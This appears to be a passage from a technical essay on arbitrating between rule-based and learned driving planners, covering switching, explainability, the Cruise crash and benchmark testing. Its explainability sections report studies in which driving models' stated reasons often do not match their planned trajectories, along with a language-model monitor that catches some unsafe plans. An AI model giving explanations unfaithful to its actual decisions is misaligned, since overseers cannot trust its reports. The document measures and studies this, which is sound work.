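The simplest remedy for weaving is to require the learned plan to have a larger lead to start an override than to continue one. Engineers call this hysteresis. A thermostat works the same way, turning the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 so that it doesn't keep switching on and off around 20.

It also helps if the arbiter keeps the chosen planner in control for a minimum holding time after each switch. The following trace compares these remedies over eight decisions, using made-up values for the learned plan's lead. With one threshold, the car overtakes whenever the lead is at least 0.05. With two, it starts at 0.05 and stops only when the lead falls below 0.01. The last column adds a holding time of one second.

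| Time (s) | Lead of the learned plan | One threshold | Two thresholds | Two thresholds and holding time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.04 | Follow | Follow | Follow |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | Overtake | Overtake | Overtake |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | Follow | Overtake | Overtake |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | Overtake | Overtake | Overtake |
| 0.4 | 0.03 | Follow | Overtake | Overtake |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | Overtake | Overtake | Overtake |
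| 0.6 | 0.00 | Follow | Follow | Overtake |
| 0.7 | 0.06 | Overtake | Overtake | Overtake |
| Switches | | 7 | 3 | 1 |

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026), a paper on switching in general rather than on cars, proves that a gap between the thresholds also guarantees a minimum time between switches, provided the score changes smoothly. If the lead can change by at most 0.02 per second, a gap of 0.04 guarantees two seconds between switches. But the lead in the trace falls by 0.07 in a tenth of a second, so the same gap guarantees no useful minimum. Driving scores often jump like this, for example when Mosaic's direction term drops from 1 to 0.5, so a designer would want a holding time as well.

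Choosing that time is difficult. Jäger and colleagues note that switching between two controllers can make a robot unstable even if each controller is stable alone. For their delivery robot, they measured how long the backup took to settle on the path in simulation and used the longest time, 12.45 seconds, as the minimum before the learned controller could return. On a course with sharp corners, the robot averaged 0.49 metres per second with switching, compared with 0.73 for the learned controller alone. Some of the learned controller's extra speed was unsafe, because it had strayed more than the permitted metre from the path, but Jäger and colleagues also attribute the slowdown to their cautious minimum time. A car at 50 km/h would travel 173 metres in 12.45 seconds.

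For an overtake, it makes more sense to keep the chosen planner until the car has finished overtaking than for a fixed number of seconds. The car would commit to the learned plan when it pulls out and compare the planners again once it is back in its lane.

Committing to a plan is safe only if the car can still respond to danger. Suppose the lead in the trace fell to zero at 0.6 seconds because an oncoming car had appeared. The holding time would keep the car in an overtake it should abandon. The arbiter should apply the holding time only when it compares plans on merit, and switch immediately if the current plan fails the safety check.

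As in Black-Box Simplex, the arbiter also needs a checked plan for reaching safety, both before the override and at every step during it. Early in the overtake, that plan would be to brake and move back behind the cyclist. Once the car is level with the cyclist, the plan would usually be to finish overtaking. If neither plan passes the check before the car pulls out, the car should stay in its lane.

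### Reverse switching in Neural Simplex

In the original Simplex architecture, the backup could not hand control back automatically, so someone had to re-enable the untrusted controller manually. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added an automatic return, called reverse switching, for systems in which a neural network is normally in control.

The backup takes over when the network's next action would put the system in a state from which the backup could no longer keep it safe. If control returned as soon as this was no longer true, the system would still be close to the limit, and the network might cross it again at the next step. Phan and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition for returning control, and propose two versions. One simulates the network for several steps and returns control only if none of them would trigger another switch. The other requires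 the system to be a set distance from the limit.

One test of the distance version used a small simulated rover that drives around fixed obstacles at up to 0.8 metres per second. The rover needs 0.2 metres to brake from that speed, must stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, and allows another 0.01 metres for gaps between its sensors. So at full speed, the backup takes over if the next step would bring the rover closer than 0.41 metres to an obstacle. It hands control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres is the distance the rover covers in five steps at full speed, so the backup cannot be needed again for at least four steps.

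The backup took over at least once in 456 of 10,000 runs, and it then drove for an average of 156 steps, or nearly 16 seconds. Phan and colleagues used this time to retrain the network on the actions it would have taken. In 1,000 test runs without the backup, the number that reached an unsafe limit fell from 100 to 8 after retraining. They report that the exact distance or number of simulated steps made little difference to the rover's behaviour.

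The policy studied here reverses the roles, because control returns to the rule-based planner after an override, but the same idea applies. Before handing over, the arbiter could simulate PDM-Closed for a few seconds from the car's present position and keep the learned plan if PDM-Closed would fail the safety check. While the car is level with the cyclist, PDM-Closed would fail because its paths lead back towards the rider. Once the car is ten metres ahead, PDM-Closed would probably pass the check. The rover's guarantee does not extend to the car, however, because the rover's obstacles stood still and the rover could always make itself safe by stopping.

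### Why averaging the plans is not a compromise

A designer might try to avoid an abrupt switch by blending the two plans. SAH-Drive does this when it prepares the learned planner's output, to make aggressive plans less risky. If *p*<sub>R</sub> and *p*<sub>L</sub> are the positions in the rule-based and learned plans, and *s*<sub>R</sub> and *s*<sub>L</sub> are their scores, the blended position is

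$$p = \frac{e^{\alpha s_R}\,p_R + e^{\alpha s_L}\,p_L}{e^{\alpha s_R} + e^{\alpha s_L}}$$

where *α* controls how strongly the blend favours the higher score. With *α* at 10 and scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the better plan gets more than 99 per cent of the weight. With the cyclist example's scores of 0.864 and 0.857, the weights are about 52 and 48 per cent. The formula therefore mixes the plans most evenly when the choice between them is closest.

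Suppose the cyclist is ten metres ahead, in the middle of the lane. After three seconds, the rule-based plan puts the car 12 metres further along, still behind the cyclist. The learned plan puts it 33 metres along and two metres to the left, well past the cyclist. The blend averages the two, putting the car about 23 metres along and one metre to the left. By then the cyclist has also reached about 23 metres, and the car hits the cyclist because one metre to the left is not enough to clear them.

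In SAH-Drive, Fan and colleagues blend the planners' proposals before the simulated controller turns them into motion. This helps make the resulting path drivable, but the path could still lead into a cyclist. Their ablations do not test SAH-Drive without blending, so the effect of blending on the results is unknown.

Averaging the learned and rule-based plans is reasonable when they differ only slightly, such as when both pass a van on the left but at different distances. It fails when one plan goes in front of a road user and the other stays behind, or when they pass an obstacle on opposite sides. An arbiter that blends plans should first confirm that they don't differ in either of these ways, then run the safety check on the blended plan itself.

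## Making each choice explainable

The policy makes the rule-based planner the default because people can read the reasons behind its plans. That is a good reason only if the plans really are readable, and if reading them helps someone find a fault or understand a crash. "Interpretable" can also mean three different things, and a car may have one without the others:

- With a readable planner, an engineer can follow every step from the list of nearby objects to the finished plan.
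- With a traceable arbiter, an engineer can see which plans it compared, which checks each plan failed and how each one scored.
- With a usable explanation, a particular person, such as a passenger or a crash investigator, learns what they need to know in terms they understand.

PDM-Closed is readable, but it scores 9,000 proposals a minute, and a passenger couldn't make sense of a log of them. Mosaic's arbiter is traceable, but one of its two planners relies on a neural network. A car could also give passengers a clear explanation that doesn't reflect how it chose its plan.

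### What a traceable arbiter leaves unexplained

Le Large and colleagues treat each planner as a black box and check and score its plans outside it, so that engineers can trace every choice. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary queue 45 metres ahead, just after a bend. Under the rule-based plan, the car holds its speed for almost a second and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. Under the learned plan, it brakes almost at once, at 3 metres per second squared. The minimum time to collision is 2.7 seconds for the learned plan and 2.1 seconds for the rule-based plan, so the arbiter chooses the learned plan.

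The trace shows why the system chose the learned plan, but not why FlowDrive\* proposed it. The network may have responded to the queue, or to the bend, where most drivers in its training data slowed down with or without a queue. If it responded to the bend, the planner might brake too late for a queue on a straight road, and the trace would not show that risk.

FlowDrive\* uses a hand-written scorer to pick its plan from 30 candidates, so engineers can trace the choice one step further back. They can see why the scorer chose one candidate over the other 29, but not why the network generated those 30. If the car stores the random numbers the network started from, engineers can at least reproduce the plan. They can then remove the queue from the recorded scene and see whether the planner still brakes.

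Where a plan came from matters for repairs, even if a good enough safety check may justify letting the car follow it. After a crash, engineers can use the trace to find which weight, margin or check let a bad plan through, and change it. If the fault is in the network, they have no line of code to correct and have to retrain the network and test it again.

A complete trace can also contain very little information. When its two plans score the same, Mosaic follows the learned plan only because that plan wins ties.

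Using a rule-based plan by default makes more of the car's driving easy to explain, but mostly on ordinary roads, where few people will ask why the car did something. Overrides will probably be more common in unusual scenes, because the rule-based planner PDM-Closed does worst there. So an investigator is more likely to be asking about a learned plan than a passenger on a routine trip is.

### Why rule-based plans can be hard to read

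*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the internal steps of three rule-based planners, including PDM-Closed. The traces list the relevant road users, the active safety constraints, the candidate plans, their scores and the final choice. They are the best evidence of a planner's reasoning because they come from the same computation that produced the plan, rather than being reconstructed afterwards.

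But the raw traces were hard to use because they mixed reasons for the decision with loop counters and temporary values, and because each planner used different terms. A planner based on the Intelligent Driver Model works with gaps and accelerations, while PDM-Closed works with proposals and scores. Gao and colleagues had to translate every trace into a common form with four parts: the scene, the constraint, the candidates and the decision. Even a readable planner therefore needs extra software to produce a usable explanation, and that software can leave out something important.

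A set of rules also becomes harder to understand as it grows. Twenty rules that each may or may not apply give more than a million combinations, so an engineer may understand every rule and still not foresee what they do together. According to Gao and colleagues, driverless fleets use several rule-based modules, each specialised for one type of situation. The researchers' own three planners sometimes made different choices in the same scene. To explain a plan from such a system, an engineer first has to explain why the module that produced it was in charge.

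Tuned weights are easy to read but hard to justify. In the cyclist example, an engineer can see from the trace that Mosaic's weight of 7 for time to collision decided the choice, but not why the weight is 7 rather than 8.

The most serious limit is that a rule-based planner usually gets its inputs from learned perception software. If that software misses a pedestrian, the planner's trace will accurately show that it drove on because its inputs showed a clear road. Le Large and colleagues inspected the 16 at-fault collisions that remained in Mosaic's main test and found that the arbitration logic caused none of them. Five involved false or unstable object detections in the recordings, and four reflected perception noise and the limits of the constant-velocity forecast, errors that reading the rules more closely would not have prevented.

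### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles per hour.

Cruise's software was designed to pull the car over after certain kinds of collision. According to the company's November 2023 recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so it made the car pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise also hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's January 2024 report includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the car's side cameras throughout, but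 the software did not keep track of her.

Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact, because a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard. The rule was easy to read and the car followed it. A trace reading "side impact, so pull over" would have described the computation accurately but misdescribed what had happened on the road.

Because an explicit rule prescribed the manoeuvre, engineers could look for the condition that had triggered it and change the response. About five weeks after the crash, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and said that the car would have remained stationary with the new software. If a planner had learned from examples to pull over, engineers would probably have had to retrain it and then show that it no longer did so. This is a single case with no learned system for comparison, so it doesn't show how much time the explicit rule saved.

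The rule was much less useful for explaining the perception failure. It showed which incorrect information had made the car move, but not why the software had lost track of a person the car had just hit. Finding that out required camera images and the perception software's records.

### Driving models that state their reasons

Developers of some learned planners claim that their models can now explain their choices. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and produces text and a driving plan. Nvidia's Alpamayo models generate a short explanation, such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red", and then a trajectory. If the explanation gave the real reason for the plan, the rule-based planner would lose much of its advantage.

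Nvidia calls the explanation for a driving decision a chain of causation. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes training examples that link each decision only to the factors that motivated it. The examples exclude causes that appear later in the recording, because the model had no access to them at the time of the decision.

However, the images can also influence the plan without going through the sentence. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that a language model first processes the images, the car's recent movement and a prompt, and writes the sentence. A second network, the action expert, then turns random noise into accelerations and curvatures, which give the trajectory. The action expert draws on everything the language model has processed, including the images, so it can use the sentence but can also plan without it.

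### Whether the reasons are true

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked 150 explanations from Alpamayo 1.5 by hand. They counted an explanation as reliable if it described the scene correctly, proposed a safe manoeuvre and gave a coherent reason for it. A third of the explanations failed, mostly because they described something the camera images did not support. One explanation described the car as keeping its distance from a vehicle directly ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane.

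Among the 100 reliable explanations, 26 came with a trajectory that did not carry out the stated manoeuvre, so only 74 of the 150 cases had both a reliable explanation and a matching plan. Yu and colleagues selected scenes to cover many kinds of driving, so these rates do not apply to an average trip.

Reliability varied greatly with the manoeuvre:

| Stated decision | Reliable explanations |
|---|---|
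| Keep the lane | 61 of 75 |
| Follow the vehicle ahead | 40 of 52 |
| Change lanes | 16 of 42 |
| Accelerate to overtake | 3 of 10 |

The explanations were least reliable for lane changes and overtaking. This is a problem for an arbiter that uses PDM-Closed as its baseline, because those are the maneuvers where a learned planner has most to add.

A mismatch between a plan and its explanation can still warn that the plan is unsafe. Seven of the 26 mismatched trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. Yu and colleagues built a monitor that gives a language model the explanation, the trajectory and the car's position relative to its lane. Using Claude Opus 5.5, the monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe plans and 18 of the 91 safe ones.

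Those false alarms would do little harm under a rule-based default, because the car would keep the rule-based plan. But the monitor missed two unsafe plans whose explanations matched. People had also removed the unreliable explanations before this test, which a car would have to do by itself.

### Whether the plan depends on the words

An explanation can match a plan without having influenced it. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this by editing the model's text before it produced a trajectory. They might change "nudge left" to "nudge right" while keeping the images the same. To allow for sensitivity to wording, they subtracted the change in trajectory that a harmless paraphrase caused. They also measured how far the plan moved when the camera images were blank.

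The table gives the average shift in the planned positions, in metres, on the same set of real driving scenes:

| Model | Text deleted | Stated decision changed | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Less than 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

Deleting AutoVLA's text affected its plan more than changing the text's meaning did, which suggests that the plan depended more on having some text than on the text's content. Changing the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's explanation did affect its plan, but deleting the explanation changed the plan no more than rewording it did. The model could therefore plan much the same way without an explanation, though a false one could still lead it to a worse plan.

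Manalu and colleagues call the link between words and plans weak because changing Alpamayo 1.5's stated decision had at most a fifth of the effect of blanking its cameras. That comparison is harsh, since a car without cameras loses almost everything it needs to plan. A shift of 0.64 metres is also substantial when the stated decision is a small nudge within the lane. *VLADriveBench* (2026) tests the same link in a simulator and, according to Yu and colleagues, found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning shapes its actions, but the reasoning of another model, ORION, does not.

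In another test of 155 scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 ended up on the side given in its explanation in only 71, about what chance would produce. But Manalu and colleagues judged the direction from the sideways position of the trajectory's endpoint, which a bend in the road can distort. Yu and colleagues give an example in which the car's explanation was that it would nudge left, but it ended 6.6 metres to the right of its original heading. The explanation was correct, because the lane itself curved right and the car had moved from 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it.

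### The 94 and 44 per cent figures

*Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) describes two simulated routes, chosen as illustrations, on which a model called MindDrive produced plans that did not match its stated decisions. The mismatch occurred in 94 per cent of frames on one route and 44 per cent on the other. Across 219 routes, the mismatch rate was 83.5 per cent for decisions about speed, so the 94 per cent run was fairly typical and the 44 per cent run was unusually good.

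The size of the mismatch depends partly on how the decisions were classified. A plan counted as accelerating if its speed rose by more than 1 metre per second, and as keeping its speed if it changed by less. MindDrive can state that it will "maintain" a slow, moderate or fast speed, and all three counted as keeping the present speed. In 15,360 of 24,317 frames, MindDrive stated one of these while planning to accelerate. A passenger may not see a contradiction if a car pulling away from a junction states that it will maintain a moderate speed.

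On the simpler question of whether the car would yield (slow down or stop), the words and the plan disagreed on 19.8 per cent of frames. Most of their agreement on the other frames could have arisen by chance, since both usually had the car not yielding. Two unrelated outputs with the same rates of yielding would have disagreed only slightly more often.

A stronger test is to force MindDrive to state a particular decision and see whether its plan follows. In the main test of this kind, the plan matched the forced decision on only 27 to 30 per cent of frames. The candidate plans for different decisions were nearly identical, ending about half a metre apart on average, so changing the stated decision could not change the driving much.

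Zhang and colleagues trained their own model on several versions of each scene, which showed the car stopping, slowing, keeping speed or accelerating where each was possible. When they forced the model to take a particular decision, its plan followed that decision on at least 99 per cent of frames. On ten simulated routes, its plan differed from its stated decision on 1.8 per cent of frames, compared with 80.1 per cent for MindDrive. Learned planners can therefore be trained to produce plans that match their stated decisions, at least for speed.

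That did not make the car reliably safe. Each model collided once on each of the two illustrative routes. Because the model kept replanning, the car's movement over the next few seconds differed from the stated decision on 52.4 per cent of frames. An accurate explanation of one plan may therefore not explain the manoeuvre that follows.

The same design lets a hand-written rule make the decision while a learned planner works out the trajectory. When Zhang and colleagues added rules for red lights and imminent collisions, the trajectory followed the rule's decision in 7,372 of 7,375 steps. An engineer can then see why the car decided to stop, but not why it chose that exact braking profile. With the rules added, the driving score in this test fell slightly, from 53.09 to 51.57.

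Gao and colleagues try to get faithful explanations by training a model on the traces of rule-based planners. With three cameras, adding detailed traces reduced the model's average position error over three seconds from 0.47 to 0.26 metres. They argue that the reasoning is tied to the plan by construction, which is true of the training examples because one computation produced both. However, the trained model could still write a plausible trace and plan independently of it, and a lower position error does not rule this out. Editing the trace, as Manalu and colleagues did with other models, would be a better test.

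### A record for each override

An arbiter can give a dependable account of its own choice even if the learned planner cannot explain itself. It needs to save what it compared at the moment of the decision, along with enough information to repeat the comparison later. The following record covers the car approaching the queue. It uses Mosaic's subscores, the policy's two conditions and made-up values:

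| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and situation | 14:02:07.3, 50 km/h, stationary queue 45 m ahead |
| Inputs | Tracked objects with confidence values, forecasts, map version and camera images |
| Rule-based plan | Hold speed for 0.9 s, then brake at 4 m/s²; full list of positions and speeds attached |
| Learned plan | Brake after 0.1 s at 3 m/s²; full list of positions and speeds attached |
| Collision, drivable-area, direction and progress-gate terms | 1.0 for both plans |
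| Time to collision | Rule-based 0.70, learned 0.90 |
| Progress | Rule-based 0.65, learned 0.60 |
| Comfort | 1.0 for both plans |
| Mosaic total, for comparison | Rule-based 0.725, learned 0.807 |
| Safety margin | Lead in time to collision 0.20, standard error 0.02, lower bound 0.125, required 0.10 |
| Human-likeness margin | Model confidence 0.50 against 0.20, ratio 2.5, required 2 |
| Rejected checks | None; both plans and the plan for returning control passed |
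| Software | Perception 8.2, rule-based planner 3.1, learned planner 5.4, human-driving model 1.7, arbiter 2.0, random seed 40817 |
| Reason code | MERIT: learned plan clearly safer and more human-like |
| Outcome | Override lasted 4.8 s; car stopped 11 m behind the queue |

The lower bound subtracts 3.77 standard errors from the lead to allow for a minute of repeated decisions. The total score did not affect this decision, but recording it helps engineers see how often the policy and Mosaic's rule would have led to different choices.

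Other overrides need different reason codes. NECESSITY would mean that the rule-based planner had no acceptable plan, and HOLD would mean that the car was finishing a manoeuvre it had already begun. Without these codes, an engineer might see the car following a learned plan that had no lead over the rule-based one and wrongly conclude that the margin had failed.

The arbiter, the part of the program that chooses between the plans, should also write the reason code for each choice. If a language model wrote the reason afterwards, engineers would have to test it in the same way as Alpamayo's explanations. They can test the arbiter's reason code by running the recorded inputs through the same software version and confirming that it makes the same choice. They should then reduce the learned plan's lead until it no longer clears the margin, at which point the arbiter should switch to the rule-based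 plan.

The Cruise crash shows that the inputs matter as much as the scores. If the perception software had placed the queue in the wrong lane, every later entry in the record could be correct and the car could still be in danger. Camera images take up far more space than the rest, so the car might keep them only for the seconds around an override. Storing position, heading and speed for two eight-second plans, ten times a second, takes only about 92 megabytes an hour at four bytes per number, so the car could keep both plans for the whole drive, including moments when it refused an override it should have allowed.

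A passenger needs much less, perhaps one line on a screen. It could read "This plan leaves more time to stop before the queue," which the record supports. "I braked because of the queue" would go beyond the record, since nobody knows why the network planned to brake.

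## Testing the combined system

An override record shows why the arbiter chose a plan, but not whether that choice improved the drive. To justify the policy, engineers have to show that the combined system drives better than either planner used alone with the same verifier, that overrides improve the outcome when they occur, and that refusing to override does not leave the car stuck.

### Comparing the combination with each planner alone

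Every run must use the same verifier because the verifier can improve results by itself, as it did for Mosaic's collisions. It also accounts for part of Mosaic's 1.2-point lead over the original FlowDrive\* on Val14's reactive test. When Le Large and colleagues ran FlowDrive\* with Mosaic's verifier, it scored 93.37 compared with Mosaic's 94.18, so choosing between planners added only 0.8 points.

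A few scenarios explain much of that gain. Mosaic scored zero in 17 scenarios, and FlowDrive\* with the same verifier scored zero in 23. Replacing six zeros with typical scores raises the average over 1,118 scenarios by about half a point. Whether this could be luck depends on how many of FlowDrive\*'s zeros Mosaic avoided and how many new ones it added. If it avoided six and added none, a result that one-sided would occur by chance about once in 64 tries. If it avoided 12 and added six, a result at least that favorable would occur by chance about once in eight. A test of a combined system should therefore report both counts.

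On interPlan, Mosaic scores 54 and FlowDrive\* scores 44. A system that used the better planner for each of the eight scene types, without ever switching during a scene, would average 49.6. More than half of Mosaic's gain could therefore have come from choosing one planner per type, although this comparison chooses the planners after seeing their scores. Most of the rest comes from the ten accident sites.

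Distelzweig and colleagues tested PDM+PPO, which lets the learned plan override the rule-based one only when necessary, in eight kinds of simulated traffic. These included IDM vehicles, replayed recordings, and self-taught drivers with aggressive, normal and cautious styles. The combination scored higher than either of its planners alone in seven of the eight kinds across 1,000 dense scenes, and in all eight across 1,000 randomly chosen scenes. One simulator's quirks are unlikely to explain such a consistent result. However, when the learned planner ran alone, it lacked the one-second check that the combination applies to its actions, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the check and how much from switching between planners.

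### Wrong overrides and missed overrides

An average score mixes good decisions with bad ones. A wrong override leaves the car worse off than the rule-based plan would have. A missed override keeps the rule-based plan when the learned one would have left the car better off.

| | Learned plan would turn out better | Rule-based plan would turn out better |
|---|---|---|
| Arbiter overrides | Correct override | Wrong override |
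| Arbiter refuses | Missed override | Correct refusal |

A log of the drive cannot reveal either mistake, because the car followed only one of the plans. A simulator can try both:

1. Save the state of the whole scene just before the override.
2. Run the scene with the override, including the return of control to the rule-based planner.
3. Go back to the saved state and run the scene with the rule-based planner throughout.
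4. Compare collisions, near misses and progress over the same period.

To find missed overrides, engineers take a case where the system kept the rule-based plan and simulate it again, this time forcing the learned plan to override. They have to simulate the whole manoeuvre because each decision controls the car for only a tenth of a second.

An arbiter refuses too many overrides for engineers to rerun every case, so they have to take a sample. Suppose they choose 2,000 refusals at random from separate situations and rerun each with the override forced, and the override clearly helps in 30. The estimated rate of missed overrides is then 1.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 2 per cent. A random sample will seldom include the rare refusal that leads to a crash, so engineers should also rerun every refusal after which the car nearly collided or stood still for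 a long time.

The rates of wrong and missed overrides both matter. An arbiter that never overrides makes no wrong overrides and could get an excellent safety score, even if it leaves the car stuck behind a broken-down van. Raising the margin usually reduces wrong overrides and increases missed ones, so a test should report both rates at several margins. It should also separate mistakes by severity, because a system that saves a few seconds in each of 300 overrides but causes collisions in two others is dangerous despite its high count of helpful overrides.

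The closest published evidence on wrong overrides comes from four scenario types in which Mosaic did worse than the better of its two planners. Le Large and colleagues attribute those losses to occasional switches to the weaker plan. Testers could identify these switches from paired runs but not from average scores.

The value of paired runs depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. If other road users always take their most likely action, each pair needs to be run only once, but the test leaves out unlikely actions, such as a sudden swerve, that can make an overtake dangerous. Varying their behaviour and repeating each pair many times would give a fairer estimate.

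### When the arbiter's score resembles the benchmark's

PDM-Closed, FlowDrive\* and Mosaic all choose plans with formulas close to the one nuPlan uses to grade them, so a high grade partly reflects that similarity. PDM+PPO's arbiter even uses the benchmark's own scoring formula to choose among the learned planner's actions.

A scorer of this kind can raise test scores substantially. In their 2025 paper on proposals, Distelzweig and colleagues had PDM-Closed's scorer choose among 15 plans from Diffusion Planner. The combined system scored 91 on Val14's reactive test, compared with 82 for Diffusion Planner alone in the results that Wang and colleagues list. On interPlan, it scored about 26, only a point higher than Diffusion Planner alone. Some of the nine-point gain on Val14 must be real, because the scorer rejects plans that lead to collisions. To find out how much, engineers need a measure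 that the arbiter did not use to choose plans.

Obedience to road signs is one such measure. Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026), in *TrafficSignBench*, wrote automatic checks for 34 signs and placed the signs on maps of real Moscow streets. Their scenes require a decision. In some, for example, the shortest way to the destination is prohibited and a longer legal route is available. A planner succeeds only if it obeys the sign and also reaches its destination. The test has 5,800 scenes:

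| Planner | Type | Reached destination | Obeyed the sign and reached destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, five versions | Rule-based | 51–66% | 7.2–9.0% |
| PPO | Learned | 68% | 3.2% |
| CaRL | Learned | 74% | 2.9% |
| PlanT-2 | Learned | 56% | 5.9% |
| PlanT-2, retrained on drives that obey the signs | Learned | 75% | 72.3% |
| The first four rows with explicit sign rules added | Both | 66–81% | 64.3–80.0% |

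Among the standard planners, CaRL reached its destination most often but scored lowest for obeying signs. *CaRL* (2025) reports a score of 90.6 for the method on nuPlan's reactive test, the highest of the learned planners it compares. A good nuPlan score therefore does not show that a planner obeys signs.

The rule-based planner did only slightly better than the learned ones. None of the standard planners, including IDM, had explicit access to the sign rules, so their failures are weak evidence about whether rules or learning work better. When Smirnova and colleagues added explicit constraints, such as braking hard before a stop line, CaRL did best, at 80 per cent, followed by PPO and then IDM. A designer could therefore apply the same legal checks to both plans before the arbiter compares them.

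Retraining PlanT-2 also worked. When Smirnova and colleagues removed the signs' identities from the retrained planner's input, its success rate on 580 scenes fell from 73 to 15 per cent, so it had learned to use the signs. But in a quarter of its test runs, it obeyed the sign and still failed to reach the destination. The test also leaves out some difficulties, since planners receive information about the signs directly instead of reading them with cameras, and each scene tests mainly one rule. Smirnova and colleagues did not test PDM-Closed or FlowDrive.

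### When the planner, verifier and scorer share an error

PDM-Closed, Mosaic's verifier and Mosaic's scorer all rely on the constant-velocity forecast, so all three can misjudge a pedestrian who stops halfway across the road.

Val14 is a poor test for forecasting errors. When Distelzweig and colleagues gave PDM-Closed the true future movements of all other road users in the non-reactive test, its score rose only from 92.84 to 93.80. Without any forecast, its score fell to 41. Having no forecast therefore lowers the score sharply, but a crude forecast scores almost as well as a perfect one, so a system can score well even if its forecast is wrong when people behave unexpectedly.

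Few of Mosaic's 16 remaining collisions are useful for judging the forecast either. Besides the five with faulty detections, five began with the car already colliding or about to collide, and Le Large and colleagues judged all ten unavoidable for any planner. In two more, the benchmark counted the car as at fault for a collision that the other road user had caused. That leaves only the four linked to the forecast and perception noise. If the same ten unavoidable collisions also occurred with the original planners, the verifier reduced the rest from 15 to six, a larger proportional improvement than the fall from 25 to 16.

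A better test would use scenes in which the constant-velocity assumption is false, such as a cyclist swerving or a parked van pulling out. Suppose the planner and the verifier each miss the danger in 10 per cent of these scenes. Both would miss it in 1 per cent if their errors were independent, but the figure could be close to 10 per cent if they rely on the same forecast. Engineers can measure the effect of sharing a forecast by giving the verifier a different one, or a reachable set, and counting how many more dangerous plans it rejects.

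### When the simulated traffic suits one kind of planner

IDM vehicles follow the centre of their lane and react only to what is ahead of them. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) points out that these vehicles ignore a car trying to merge from the next lane, then brake too hard when it moves in anyway. A planner that stays in its lane, like PDM-Closed, rarely has to negotiate with them, and an aggressive planner can exploit how passive they are.

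Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the IDM vehicles with a diffusion model of traffic. To save computing time, the model controls only the vehicles most likely to interact with the tested car, based on their distance, relative speed and heading. The others replay their recordings. The table compares closed-loop scores in the two kinds of traffic:

| Planner | Type | Random scenes, IDM traffic | Random scenes, learned traffic | Hard scenes, IDM traffic | Hard scenes, learned traffic |
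|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 91.64 | 90.62 | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| IDM | Rule-based | 72.42 | 70.75 | 62.26 | 57.49 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rule-based, with learned correction | 91.29 | 90.48 | 76.07 | 67.44 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 83.21 | 88.46 | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| PlanTF | Learned | 78.86 | 84.98 | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| Replay of the human recording | – | 75.86 | 94.25 | 68.80 | 85.85 |

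In random scenes, PDM-Closed remains the best planner, but its lead over Diffusion Planner shrinks from eight points to two. In hard scenes, it goes from leading Diffusion Planner by six points to trailing it by eight, and it also falls behind PlanTF. A rule-based default still looks reasonable on ordinary roads, but a margin tuned in IDM traffic could block too many good overrides in difficult scenes.

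The hard scenes are a biased sample. Hagedorn and colleagues explain that the researchers who chose them ran PDM-Closed on 100 candidates of each type and kept the 20 on which it scored lowest. This selection explains why PDM-Closed does badly on the hard scenes, but not why it lost another eight points when only the traffic changed.

Learned traffic may have its own bias. The same replayed human drive scored 18 points higher in random scenes when the traffic was learned, presumably because the surrounding vehicles moved more as they had in the recording. Planners trained to copy recorded drivers may benefit for the same reason.

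Hagedorn and colleagues tested 14 planners with SMART, a different learned traffic model, and found that nearly all scores fell. Scores dropped for imitation-trained planners in simple scenes and for rule-based planners in harder scenes that required interaction. Both studies found this weakness in rule-based planners, but their results differ on whether imitation planners do better overall in realistic traffic. In interPlan's lane-change scenarios, Hagedorn and colleagues also found that learned planners deteriorated abruptly at their limits, while rule-based planners maintained reasonable basic behaviour. This is a good argument for a rule-based default, even where the learned planner has the higher average score, because gradual failure gives the arbiter more time to react.

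The choice of scenes can matter more than the choice of traffic. In the eight-traffic test, the learned planner beat PDM-Closed in dense scenes and lost to it in random scenes, regardless of the traffic. Even after 100 billion simulated steps of training, the learned planner's collision rate among IDM vehicles still differed from its rate among copies of itself. A learned planner can therefore look much safer than it is if its test uses the traffic it trained with.

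### Planners that might make overrides unnecessary

A combined system should also beat simpler designs that need no arbiter. GIGAFLOW is purely learned, and its reported score on Val14's reactive test is 93.8, against 94.18 for Mosaic. Raising about four of the 1,118 scenarios from zero to a perfect score would close that gap. On ordinary roads, then, Mosaic has almost no measured advantage over a strong learned planner. But GIGAFLOW is closed-source, so other researchers can't run it with Mosaic's verifier to make a fair comparison.

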